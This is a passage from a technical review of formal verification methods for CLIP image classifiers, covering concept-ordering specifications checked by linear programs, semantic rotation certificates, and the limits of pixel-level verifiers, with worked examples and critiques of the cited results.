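Mangal and colleagues write specifications in a small logical language called Con_spec, which has two basic statements about a picture. The statement predict(c) is true if the classifier gives the picture the class c, and con₁ > con₂ is true if the picture shows concept con₁ more strongly than concept con₂. "And", "or" and "not" combine these into longer statements. A typical specification is

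predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears,

which requires wheels to be stronger than ears in every picture that the classifier labels "truck". The idea is that the classifier should choose "truck" for the right reasons.

Con_spec also has an abbreviation, hasCon, for "the picture contains this concept". hasCon requires the concept to be stronger than every other concept on the list. Taken literally, this rule means no picture could contain both wheels and metal, since each would have to be stronger than the other. Mangal and colleagues usually avoid this problem by comparing a concept only with concepts irrelevant to the picture.

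To measure how strongly a concept is present in a picture, they put the concept's name into about 70 caption templates, such as "a photo containing a {} object", average the text embeddings, and rescale the average to length one, giving q_con. The concept's strength is the cosine between q_con and the picture's embedding z. The boundary between embeddings where one concept is stronger and those where another is stronger is therefore flat, like the boundary between two classes.

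Any proof is then about "wheels" as CLIP represents the word. Dankworth and Schwalbe (*Attack logics, not outputs*, 2025) object that CLIP's embeddings can be too imprecise for similar terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon". They add that simple visual concepts may be clearest in a network's early layers and fade before the final embedding.

The orderings come from RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with human labels for 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues count an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70 percent of the class's training photographs have it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 orderings, out of 522 for all ten classes. On test photographs of trucks, CLIP satisfied these orderings consistently, except for those involving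 text. For the formal check, Mangal and colleagues kept only orderings that held for more than 95 percent of the training photographs, which left 37 for trucks and 32 for cars.

### From pictures to embeddings

Let B be a set of pictures and f(B) the set of their embeddings. Mangal and colleagues prove that a Con_spec specification holds for every picture in B exactly when it holds for every vector in f(B). This holds because both basic statements depend on a picture only through its embedding, so each is true of the picture exactly when it is true of the embedding. Combining statements with "and", "or" and "not" preserves this agreement, so it extends to every statement in the language.

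The theorem removes the image encoder from the check only if the set f(B) is known, and nobody can write that set down. Mangal and colleagues use a box instead, but the equivalence then no longer holds, because a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any image.

### The linear program

For each class, Mangal and colleagues calculate the mean μ_i and the standard deviation σ_i of each of the 512 entries, or features, of the embedding over the training photographs. To check the truck specification, the solver looks for a vector z that meets three conditions:

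- Box: μ_i − γσ_i ≤ z_i ≤ μ_i + γσ_i for every feature i, where γ sets the size of the box.
- Class: ⟨z, u_truck⟩/‖z‖ > ⟨z, u_c⟩/‖z‖ for each of the nine other classes c.
- Violated ordering: ⟨z, q_ears⟩/‖z‖ > ⟨z, q_wheels⟩/‖z‖.

Both sides of each inequality are divided by the length ‖z‖, which is not linear in z. Multiplying both sides by ‖z‖ leaves only linear conditions. If no vector satisfies all of them, this proves the specification for the box.

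To measure how badly the specification fails, the solver replaces the last condition with

⟨z, q_ears⟩ ≥ ⟨z, q_wheels⟩ + ε

and looks for the largest possible ε. A positive result is the size of the worst violation, and a negative one proves the specification. Mangal and colleagues used a solver called SCIP, which needed at most a few seconds for each specification.

We can solve a two-dimensional example by hand. Let the text vectors be (0.96, 0.28) for "truck", (0.28, 0.96) for "cat", (1, 0) for "wheels" and (0.6, 0.8) for "ears". Then "truck" beats "cat" when z₁ > z₂, and "wheels" beats "ears" when z₁ > 2z₂. Suppose half of the truck photographs have the embedding (4, 1) and the other half (8, 3). All of them satisfy the specification. The embeddings have mean (6, 2), and their two features have standard deviations 2 and 1.

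The violation is ε = 0.8z₂ − 0.4z₁, so the solver makes z₂ as large and z₁ as small as the box and the class condition allow.

| γ | Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Worst vector | Largest ε | Photographs in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 1.75 to 2.25 | (5.5, 2.25) | −0.4 | None |
| 1 | 4 to 8 | 1 to 3 | (4, 3) | 0.8 | All |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 0 to 4 | (4, 4) | 1.6 | All |

At γ = 0.25 the solver proves the specification, but the box contains no photographs. At γ = 1 the box contains every photograph, and the solver finds a counterexample that combines the low first feature of one group with the high second feature of the other, a combination no photograph has. At γ = 2 the corner (2, 4) would give a larger ε, but the classifier labels it "cat", so the solver stops at (4, 4), where the two classes tie.

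### Results for CLIP and for a separate classifier

Mangal and colleagues ran the check on CLIP ViT-B/16, whose zero-shot accuracy on the RIVAL10 test photographs was 98.79 percent. They tried γ = 0.25, 1 and 2. The solver found a counterexample for every truck and car specification in every box. The violation was about 0.3 at γ = 0.25 and about 6 at γ = 2. The researchers conclude that either CLIP has a problem or the boxes are too permissive, and they suggest checking a softer property that tolerates small violations.

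Because ‖z‖ has been cancelled, ε equals the difference between the cosines multiplied by the length of z. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, measured embeddings before rescaling for the related ViT-B/32 model, and their figures imply a typical length of about 10.4. If ViT-B/16 is similar, an ε of 0.3 is a cosine difference of about 0.03. At γ = 2, no vector in the box can be longer than √5 times the typical length, or about 23, so an ε of 6 means a cosine difference of at least 0.26. That is as large as the average cosine Ren and colleagues found between a picture and the name of its own class, so for a photograph labelled "truck", the cosine with ears is unlikely to exceed the cosine with wheels by that much.

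The two reported values also imply that a smaller box would have passed. The largest ε of a linear program like this one is a concave function of γ, so below γ = 0.25 it lies on or below the straight line through the two points. That line reaches zero at γ ≈ 0.16, so a specification with these typical values can be proved for every box smaller than that.

Mangal and colleagues also checked a ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier with 96.73 percent accuracy on RIVAL10. It has no text encoder, so they fitted a linear map with an offset, z = Mw + d, from its embeddings w to CLIP's embeddings of the same photographs. The map accounted for 78.6 percent of the variance on test photographs. Its errors can affect any ordering measured through it, so a counterexample may come from the map or the classifier.

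For this classifier, Mangal and colleagues drew each box from the lowest to the highest value of every feature over a group of photographs. The violations were largest for boxes around all photographs labelled with a class, smaller for boxes around the correctly labelled ones, and smallest for boxes around subgroups that activated the same pattern of neurons. Different subgroups satisfied different specifications. The researchers take these results as a sign that the tighter boxes capture the inputs on which the classifier behaves correctly.

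The decrease is weak evidence for that. A box around any subset of the photographs lies inside the box around all of them, so its largest violation cannot be higher. Random groups of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

Two truck boxes and one car box had a violation of zero for every specification. Each contained a single photograph, so the lower and upper limits of every feature were equal. Solving the linear program for such a box amounts to an ordinary test of the classifier on that photograph.

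### Orderings and labels

The class condition forces the solver to return vectors that CLIP labels "truck", so none of the CLIP counterexamples is a misclassified truck. They violate the specification because "ears" scores higher than "wheels". This need not be an error, since in a photograph of a truck with a dog at the window, the ears may be easier to see than the wheels.

Some real photographs probably violate the specifications too, since Mangal and colleagues required each ordering to hold for only 95 percent of the training photographs. RIVAL10 has about 2,100 training photographs per class, so an ordering that holds for 96 percent of the trucks fails for about 84 of them. A person can look at those 84 photographs and judge whether the model or the specification is at fault. In a follow-up by largely the same group, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case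 Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) measured how often each ordering held on real pictures instead of trying to prove it.

A user who cares about the label can check it over the same box without a solver. With a = u_truck − u_c, the lowest value of ⟨z, a⟩ in the box is

⟨μ, a⟩ − γ Σ_i σ_i |a_i|.

If this is positive for every rival class c, CLIP labels every vector in the box "truck". The result would matter more for safety than a concept ordering, but it would apply to the same questionable region.

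### How many photographs a box contains

Mangal and colleagues intended their boxes to contain many embeddings of ordinary photographs. An idealised calculation shows why this is hard to achieve in 512 dimensions. If a feature has a normal distribution, 95.45 percent of its values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. If all 512 features were also independent, the share of photographs inside the box at γ = 2 would be

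0.9545^512 ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 4 in 100 billion. At γ = 1 it would be about 1 in 10⁸⁵.

Real features are correlated, so these numbers are only an illustration. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) found an effective rank of 68 for CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO photographs, meaning that the variation is concentrated in roughly 68 of the 512 dimensions, which carried 67 percent of it. With 68 independent features, the share inside the box would be 4 percent instead of 4 in 100 billion. The true share could lie between these values or outside them, because the remaining directions still matter and the joint distribution is not Gaussian.

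A photograph is excluded if even one of its 512 features is outside its limits. The average number of features outside their limits does not depend on the correlations between features. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that individual features are close to normally distributed. If this also holds within one class, a photograph has on average 4.55 percent of its features, or about 23, outside their limits at γ = 2.

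We can argue that the smallest box contains no photographs of the class without assuming independence or normality. Every vector in this box (γ = 0.25) lies no farther from the mean than a quarter of the photographs' root-mean-square distance from it. Levi and Gilboa found that the embeddings of photographs in their COCO data formed a thin shell around the mean, at an average distance of 7.59 with a standard deviation of only 0.44. A quarter of that average is 1.9, which is 13 standard deviations below it. If the photographs of one class form a similar shell, the smallest box, which has the mildest violations, contains none of them.

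CLIP's labels depend only on the direction of z, so a proof for the box also covers any picture whose embedding lies outside the box but points in the same direction as some vector inside it. This hardly helps at γ = 0.25. If RIVAL10 classes are about as spread out as ImageNet classes, that box extends about 10 degrees from the direction of the class mean, while a typical photograph's embedding is 33 degrees away.

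Counting how many new photographs fall inside a box is easy, and a user should do it before relying on a proof.

### Ellipsoids, hulls and generated pictures

Levi and Gilboa describe the shell of image embeddings as a tilted ellipsoid. The tilt comes from correlations between features, which a box ignores. A region that follows the correlations is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ≤ r²,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the photographs' embeddings. For the ordering of wheels and ears, let a = q_wheels − q_ears. The lowest value of ⟨z, a⟩ in this ellipsoid is

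⟨μ, a⟩ − r √(aᵀΣa).

The square root is the standard deviation of the wheels-minus-ears score among the photographs. Ignoring the class conditions, a proof therefore requires an average score at least r standard deviations above zero. The left-hand side of the ellipsoid formula averages 512 over the photographs used to calculate Σ, so an ellipsoid that includes a typical photograph needs r ≈ 22.6. If the scores are normally distributed, an ordering that holds for 95 percent of photographs has an average score only about 1.6 standard deviations above zero, which is far too low for the proof to succeed.

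The ellipsoid still improves on the box, which at γ = 2 would require about 36 standard deviations if the features were independent. Both shapes contain vectors that combine moderate changes in hundreds of features, all favouring ears over wheels. Removing the empty centre of the ellipsoid does not help, because the worst vector lies on its surface.

The convex hull of a set of sample embeddings contains those embeddings and all their weighted averages. Casadio and colleagues consider it the ideal shape for a verified region but too computationally demanding to calculate precisely in many dimensions. Checking a single linear ordering doesn't require calculating the hull, because a linear function takes its lowest value over the hull at one of the samples. If CLIP labels every sample "truck", the specification holds for the whole hull exactly when it holds for each sample. In the two-dimensional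 example, the hull is the line segment from (4, 1) to (8, 3), and the specification holds along all of it.

This proof takes little compute, but it covers almost no new photographs. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) reports how often new ImageNet photographs fall inside the hull of a million training photographs, using random subsets of a ResNet18's 512 features. With 10 features, 90 percent of the new photographs fell inside. This dropped to 26 percent with 20 features and 1 percent with 30, so the hull in all 512 dimensions would contain practically none.

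A generative model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The pictures it produces from a chosen set of codes form a region that contains only pictures, so every counterexample in that region is a picture the model can generate. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) defines a realistic adversarial example in this way, as a generated picture whose class differs from that of a picture generated from a nearby code.

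Someone still has to decide how far the codes may vary. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) describes a test in which people tried to tell generated chest X-rays from real ones. When the code changed by up to 1.0, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. At 4.0 and above, they were right more than 70 percent of the time, so the paper recommends leaving guarantees for such changes out of the model's specification sheet.

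The simple linear program no longer applies when a generator defines the region. A verifier then has to analyse the generator and CLIP's image encoder together, and the usual approximations can add unrealistic pictures back into the region. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) considers pictures generated along a line between two latent codes. Even the tightest convex region around these pictures contains blends of them, and the paper reports that methods based on such regions could not prove meaningful bounds.

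### Turning a vector back into a picture

Mangal and colleagues did not show that any of their counterexamples comes from a picture. They did use CLIP-guided diffusion, in which a generative model produces a picture to match a given embedding, but on class means rather than counterexamples. The pictures generated from the car mean were imperfect but had recognisable car features. This supports the choice of the box's centre, but the counterexamples that maximise ε lie at its edges.

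The same tool could test a counterexample z*. A user would generate a picture from z*, pass it through CLIP's image encoder and check the inequalities for the new embedding. If the new embedding violates the specification, the picture is a real counterexample. Otherwise, there might still be a picture with embedding z* that the generator did not produce.

Another option is the pixel search that Salman and colleagues used to match the embedding of a second photograph, with z* as the target. The match does not have to be exact. The ordering remains violated for every embedding within a distance of

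ε / ‖q_wheels − q_ears‖

from z*. If the two concept vectors have a cosine of 0.80, an ε of 0.3 allows a distance of 0.47, or less than 3 degrees for an embedding of length 10. Salman and colleagues' typical match had a cosine of 0.98, which is more than 11 degrees off, so a mild counterexample would need a much closer match. The picture must also keep the label "truck". A vector with some room to spare on every condition would therefore be a better target than the one with the largest ε.

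Dankworth and Schwalbe propose searching for violations of concept rules directly among altered pictures. They turn a logical rule into a number that a gradient search can change, for example by replacing "and" with the smaller of two scores. Applied to CLIP and the truck specification, the search would alter a photograph x by δ to raise

min( min over c ≠ truck of ⟨f(x + δ), u_truck − u_c⟩, ⟨f(x + δ), q_ears − q_wheels⟩ )

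above zero. Any success is a picture that CLIP labels "truck" while rating ears above wheels. Dankworth and Schwalbe's own version reads concepts from a network's hidden layers with small linear classifiers, which avoids their objections to CLIP's text embeddings. Their paper sets out the method and its theory without experiments, so it does not show how often such a search would succeed.

A vector can also be compared with real photographs before it is decoded. Ahnouch and Elaachak show that the left-hand side of the ellipsoid formula, the squared Mahalanobis distance, measures how unusual an embedding is. For CLIP ViT-B/32, a picture from one of five other collections had a higher value than a COCO photograph in an average of 89.5 percent of random pairs. The threshold for flagging an embedding as unusual has to be set using real photographs. In a larger CLIP model, a threshold calculated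 from a Gaussian distribution was supposed to flag 1 percent of ordinary photographs but flagged 31 percent. A counterexample with a higher value than any real photograph is unlikely to turn up in ordinary use, but an attacker might construct a picture that produces it.

Proving that a vector is unreachable requires information about the encoder. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* proves that certain blocks inside a transformer can produce any output, but CLIP's Vision Transformers end with a layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a fixed length and then applies fixed weights and offsets to its entries, followed by multiplication by a fixed matrix. The result always lies within an ellipsoid that can be calculated from the model's weights, so any counterexample outside it is provably unreachable. Adding the ellipsoid to the solver's conditions would remove these counterexamples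 without excluding any real input, though the conditions would no longer all be linear. A vector inside the ellipsoid may still be unreachable, because the earlier layers may never produce the input needed to generate it.

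## Certifying a prediction along a described change

A box of embeddings lets hundreds of features change at once, and most of the vectors in it probably match no photograph. A user concerned about one change, such as a different shape or background, can check a single curve of embeddings instead. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) define such a curve with two prompts and calculate exactly where CLIP's label changes along it.

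### Rotating an embedding in the plane of two prompts

Suppose a photograph shows gyoza, a kind of Japanese dumpling, and the user wants to know whether CLIP would still recognise them if they were triangular. The text encoder turns "a photo of gyoza" into a vector u_a and "a photo of triangular gyoza" into a vector u_b. Together they span a plane through the centre of the sphere, which Yang and colleagues call the semantic plane. Two perpendicular unit vectors describe it:

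e₁ = u_a and e₂ = (u_b − ⟨u_b, u_a⟩u_a) / ‖u_b − ⟨u_b, u_a⟩u_a‖.

The image embedding z has a part inside this plane, of length r, and a part z_⊥ at right angles to it. Only the part inside the plane affects the similarity to the two prompts. The method rotates that part and leaves z_⊥ alone:

γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z_⊥.

At the starting angle φ_a, γ(φ) is the original embedding z. The length stays at one throughout, so the curve never leaves the sphere.

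The user also has to decide where the curve ends, because CLIP has no natural scale for how triangular something is. In the text-specified version, the curve ends at the angle of u_b. In the image-specified version, the user supplies a photograph that shows the target property, and the curve ends at the angle of that photograph's projection onto the plane. Yang and colleagues then rescale the range to run from 0 to 1.

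The rotation moves the embedding only slightly. Suppose the photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with "a photo of gyoza" and 0.28 with "a photo of triangular gyoza", and the two prompts have a cosine of 0.90. Then r ≈ 0.301, and the text-specified curve runs from 4.4 to 25.8 degrees. Along this curve, similarity to the triangular prompt rises from 0.28 to 0.30, and similarity to the plain prompt falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The embedding ends up 0.11 from where it started, because z_⊥ accounts for 91 percent of its squared length.

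The rotation keeps the image-text cosine normal at the end of the curve. Adding a whole text vector, as Dhimoïla and colleagues did with the ruby, is much cruder. However, a real change of shape may move the embedding much farther than 0.11, mostly in directions that the rotation holds fixed.

### The angles at which the label changes

Along the curve, the margin of class c over a rival c' is

m(φ) = ⟨γ(φ), u_c − u_c'⟩ = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

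where A = r⟨e₁, u_c − u_c'⟩, B = r⟨e₂, u_c − u_c'⟩ and C = ⟨z_⊥, u_c − u_c'⟩. C is the contribution of everything that the rotation leaves unchanged. With R = √(A² + B²), and ψ as the angle whose cosine is A/R and whose sine is B/R, the margin becomes

m(φ) = R cos(φ − ψ) + C.

It is zero at

φ = ψ ± arccos(−C/R).

If C is larger in magnitude than R, there is no solution, so no rotation changes which of the two classes scores higher.

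Take A = 0.03, B = −0.05 and C = 0.01, and start at φ = 0. The margin there is 0.04, as in the truck example. R is 0.0583, ψ is −59.0 degrees and arccos(−C/R) is 99.9 degrees, so class c stays ahead until 40.8 degrees. (The other solution, −158.9 degrees, lies behind the starting point.)

With K classes, a program solves this equation for each of the K − 1 rivals. The label first changes at the smallest solution ahead of the starting angle, and the program continues from there with the new label. It runs the image encoder only once and doesn't need a solver. The result divides the curve into intervals with one label each, and is sound and complete for the curve.

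A label change at 40.8 degrees matters only if the curve extends that far. If the two prompts have a cosine of 0.80, the text-specified curve ends at 36.9 degrees and the label holds throughout. If the cosine is 0.70, the curve ends at 45.6 degrees and the label changes at 0.90 of the range. A more strongly worded prompt can therefore turn a full certificate into a partial one for the same image and classes.

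Yang and colleagues found that the label for their gyoza photograph changed to "samosa" at 0.77 of the range towards "triangular". It changed to "dumplings" at 0.63 towards "a soft photo of gyoza", and did not change towards "gyoza on a plate". When they started from a samosa and moved towards "round", the label changed to "gyoza". These are plausible confusions, and someone could test them by photographing triangular gyoza.

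The calculation does not show whether the new label is wrong. Triangular gyoza are still gyoza, but the curve may be moving towards pictures of real samosas, and one of the photographs nearest to its end was a samosa. The result also depends on the choice of prompts. Here the starting prompt is almost the same as the class prompt, so rotating away from it lowers the score for "gyoza", however CLIP embeds pictures of triangular gyoza. The label changes only if another class's score rises or falls by less.

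### Comparison with ExactLine

Yang and colleagues compare their curve with a straight line between two photographs. The method for the straight line is ExactLine, which Sotoudeh and Thakur designed for piecewise-linear networks in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A typical unit in such a network passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ExactLine goes through the network layer by layer and marks every point on the line where a unit switches between these two behaviours. The network is linear between neighbouring marks, so its outputs at the marks determine its outputs everywhere between them.

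On three networks for CIFAR-10, the line from a black image to a test photograph averaged between about 2,600 and 14,000 such pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur also analysed a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. Using ExactLine, they found a stretch of "strong left" advice that testing at regular intervals had missed inside a region of "weak left" advice.

ExactLine's guarantee does not cover the CLIP ViT-B/16 that Yang and colleagues used, because Vision Transformers contain smooth operations that are not piecewise linear. The midpoint of the line also blends the two photographs, so it looks like a double exposure. The comparison therefore mainly tests which path better follows a described change.

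As a reference, Yang and colleagues used sequences of pictures in which the change happens gradually. They fitted an arc on the sphere to each sequence's embeddings and calculated the share of the arc that keeps the original label. The discrepancy is the difference between this share and the share for the path under test, averaged over the pictures. If the label holds for 77 percent of the path and 85 percent of the reference arc, the discrepancy is 8 percentage points.

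For the synthetic sequences, multimodal language models generated pictures for three classes from each of three datasets, and the researchers discarded pictures with obvious defects. The real sequences are photographs from eight datasets. The table gives selected results in percentage points.

| Change | Sequence | ExactLine | Text-specified | Image-specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of flowers | Synthetic | 19.3 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
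| Texture of pets | Synthetic | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Colour of food | Synthetic | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Colour of cars | Real | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Viewpoint on cars | Real | 31.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Colour of textured surfaces | Real | 29.9 | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| Viewpoint on aircraft | Real | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Background of aircraft | Real | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Shape of food | Real | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
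| Viewpoint on flowers | Real | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rotation usually matches the reference better than the straight line does, often by a wide margin. But for aircraft seen from different viewpoints, both are off by about 27 points, so a label certified for 80 percent of the curve might hold for only about half of the reference arc.

The real sequences probably favour the rotation. Yang and colleagues grouped photographs by their CLIP embeddings, ranked the groups by how close they were to each prompt, and then chose the pictures by hand. Because CLIP helped sort each sequence by closeness to a prompt, the sequence is likely to agree with a curve defined by the same prompt. The measure is also coarse, since two paths can keep the original label for the same share of their length and still change to different classes.

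A discrepancy of zero probably means that neither path left the original class. If the label had changed somewhere on both paths, the two shares would rarely agree to a tenth of a percentage point for every picture. A curve that never moved from z would also have scored zero in these cases. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that zeros provide limited evidence about where the boundaries are, though the zeros do show that the curve produced no false changes of label.

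The same problem affects the small non-zero values. If the reference arcs keep the original label for 92 percent of their length on average, a motionless curve would have a discrepancy of 8 points, about the same as many of the reported results. The tables don't include a motionless curve, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from finding the right boundary.

### Allowing for misalignment

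A real picture of triangular gyoza will not have an embedding exactly on the curve. Yang and colleagues therefore extend the certificate to every embedding e within a distance δ of γ(φ). As in the truck example, a movement of length δ changes the margin by at most δ‖u_c − u_c'‖. The label c is therefore safe at angle φ if, for every rival c',

m(φ) > δ‖u_c − u_c'‖.

Dividing the condition by ‖u_c − u_c'‖ gives the boundary formula again, so γ(φ) must be more than δ from the nearest boundary. The certificate now covers a tube of radius δ around the curve.

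In the worked example, let ‖u_c − u_c'‖ = 0.632 and δ = 0.05. The margin must then exceed 0.0316, which it does only up to 9.2 degrees instead of 40.8. Between 9.2 and 76.5 degrees, either class could score higher, depending on where in the tube the embedding lies. Beyond 76.5 degrees, the rival class certainly scores higher. If δ is above 0.063, the method cannot certify even the label at the starting point.

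No picture can satisfy the condition once δ reaches 1, because the required margin would then exceed the largest possible one. Since γ(φ) has length one, its margin is at most ‖u_c − u_c'‖, the limit that Lo used to explain CLIP's binding failures.

Yang and colleagues assume that every matching image and text are at most δ apart. Two unit vectors with cosine s are √(2 − 2s) apart, which is 1 or more whenever s is 0.5 or less. CLIP's matching pairs have average cosines of 0.24 to 0.30, so they are typically about 1.2 apart. For SigLIP and SigLIP 2, the average distance between matching pairs is also above 1, because it can never be smaller than the gap between the average image and the average text, which Dhimoïla and colleagues report is above 1 on both COCO and ImageNet. Under the assumption as written, δ must therefore exceed 1 for all these models, and the misalignment certificate guarantees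 nothing.

Yang and colleagues leave δ for the user to specify, because estimating the real misalignment would take annotation and calibration beyond the scope of their work. But a user who sets δ = 0.05 is assuming that all matching pairs have a cosine of at least 0.998, which is false for CLIP. Yang and colleagues also say that the bound can become conservative when the modality gap is large, but at the measured distances it can never certify anything.

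Their experiment leaves open whether a small δ is realistic. They drew random embeddings within δ of the curve and checked whether the label stayed the same. At the angles that the bound certifies, it nearly always did, as the proof requires. It also stayed the same in most other cases, so they consider the bound conservative yet reliable. But random directions are a mild test, because most barely approach a decision boundary. A real change of shape or viewpoint may be more likely to change the label than a random step.

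The modality gap can be avoided by reading δ as a bound on the distance between the changed picture's embedding and the curve. The proof requires only this bound, which could hold even if every text embedding is far away. A user could photograph a sample of real changes, measure how far their embeddings lie from the curves, and choose a δ large enough for most of them. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, that δ would also cover the next change of the same kind with a stated probability.

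This δ would probably be too large. The samosa that Yang and colleagues found near the end of the gyoza curve had a cosine of 0.92 with it, a distance of 0.40, which is more than six times the largest δ that certifies anything in the worked example. A photograph of the same gyoza in a new shape might lie closer. Measuring only the movement towards each boundary would give smaller values.

Yang and colleagues suggest combining certification with methods that narrow the modality gap. Sato and colleagues narrow it by shifting the embeddings, but this changes the classifier, so the certificate would not describe the original one. Dhimoïla and colleagues nearly closed the gap by filtering out concepts that occur in only images or only texts, with little effect on retrieval or zero-shot accuracy. That approach looks more promising, but a narrower gap between the average image and text embeddings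 does not guarantee that each image lies close to its own text.

### Do the prompts describe the change?

The direction of the curve comes from the difference between two texts, and CLIP's training does little to constrain that difference. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that the loss only compares images with texts. Two captions for the same image can have the same cosine similarity to it and still differ from each other by an amount the loss does not constrain.

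Yang and colleagues tested the link between texts and images using families of prompts that differ in one word, such as a colour. For each image, they found the most similar prompt, then ranked the other prompts twice, by similarity to that prompt and by similarity to the image. In every family, the two rankings were nearly the same for some images. This shows that a text direction can match an image direction, but not that it usually does.

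In another test, they took pairs of classes from four datasets, drew a direction from the average image of one class to the average image of the other, and sorted new images along it. The share of images from the second class rose steadily along that direction, which is good evidence that a straight direction can represent a change between two classes. But this direction came from images, whereas the certificate uses one derived from prompts.

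Wording adds further uncertainty. Yang and colleagues report that synonyms and alternative templates usually have similar text embeddings, while the embeddings of alternative class names vary more. But even similar wordings can lead to different labels, so a user should repeat the calculation for several reasonable wordings and keep the shortest certified range.

The proof therefore covers every vector on the curve without approximation, but it covers photographs only as far as their embeddings follow the curve. The evidence that they do ranges from good for cars to poor for aircraft viewpoints. Yang and colleagues say that their results should complement testing for each application and are no guarantee for safety-critical use.

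### Paths through a generative model

Each point on a path through a generative model's latent space produces a picture. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* describes ApproxLine, a tool for certifying a classifier's predictions along such a path. It turns a photograph of a face and its mirror image into two latent codes, and the codes on the line between them produce pictures of the head turning. ApproxLine follows that line through the generator and then the classifier. The line breaks into many pieces, as in ExactLine, but ApproxLine replaces groups of short pieces with boxes to save memory. The result is still sound, though less exact.

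ApproxLine also checked the effect of adding a moustache to one photograph of a face. It proved that the classifier's predictions for 30 of 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same along the whole path. The prediction for "no beard" did change, but ApproxLine proved that it stayed the same for between 83.522 and 83.528 percent of the path.

In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) object that moving along a line between two codes can change more of the picture than the user intended. For example, the person's apparent gender may change as the head turns. Their method, GCERT, searches for directions in the latent space that each change only one property. It found about 35 such directions for one collection of faces. For weather, it uses a separate generator trained on, for example, sunny and rainy street scenes.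 GCERT also retrains the generator so that the picture changes steadily along each direction.

Yuan and colleagues prove that their path contains every intermediate version of the change and nothing else, provided the steady change holds at every point. Training can encourage this condition but cannot guarantee it. They found no violation in 10,000 random checks on rotations and other geometric changes. They acknowledge that GCERT cannot certify a change that was absent from the generator's training data.

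The rotation doesn't need a generator, examples of the change or an analysis of the image encoder, so it works on a full-size CLIP model for any change that a user can put into words. The generative methods, by contrast, have to analyse the whole classifier. ApproxLine's classifier had about 25,000 units and took pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. Yuan and colleagues report that faces of 256 × 256 pixels were too large for the certification tools of the time, and CLIP ViT-B/16 takes pictures of 224 × 224 pixels.

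A user can still combine the two approaches without a proof. A generator produces pictures along the path, CLIP classifies each one, and the user compares the point where the label changes with the angle that the formula predicts. If CLIP mislabels a picture before the predicted angle, the user has a counterexample that anyone can look at.

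## Certifying a prediction against changes to pixels

To certify a label against pixel changes, a user must prove that the label stays the same for every picture within some distance of the original, which requires reasoning about the image encoder. One approach is to bound the encoder's output layer by layer, but this does not yet work at CLIP's size. Another is to classify many copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and certify the most common label. This works for an encoder of any size, but only certifies small distances.

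### Why exact verifiers stop short of CLIP

The simplest sound method gives each pixel value an interval and carries the intervals through the network. It loses precision whenever two quantities depend on the same input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts y₁ + y₂ between −4 and 4. But y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The excess multiplies with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the intermediate bounds in a digit classifier with six layers of 256 units, the output bounds moved by more than 700, while CLIP's margins are a few thousandths.

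A better method, CROWN, bounds each quantity by linear functions of the original pixels, so that terms like x₂ can cancel. To do this, it has to enclose every nonlinear operation between straight lines. A ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is easy to enclose. If its input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is at most u(x − l)/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1, this bound allows an output of 0.5 at x = 0, where the true output is 0, and each such unit adds some slack of this kind.

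To remove the slack, a complete verifier splits the problem into the cases x ≥ 0 and x < 0, computes new bounds for each, and repeats this where necessary. The number of cases can double with every split. Deciding whether a ReLU network keeps its label throughout a region is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all such problems.

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the picture. If two such quantities are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, their product is never negative, but a method that ignores their equality has to allow products as low as −1. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, report that loose bounds of this kind often cause false alarms, where the verifier cannot confirm a property that holds. They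 express a tighter bound on the product with ReLU units, for which good linear bounds already exist.

Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used a transformer with about 75,000 parameters, whose weights take up 0.3 megabytes. Verifying it needed about 1,020 megabytes on each of two graphics processors, mostly because the program stores adjustable slopes for the units in every open case. At the same ratio, the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million parameters, would need more than a terabyte per processor, though this is only a rough estimate.

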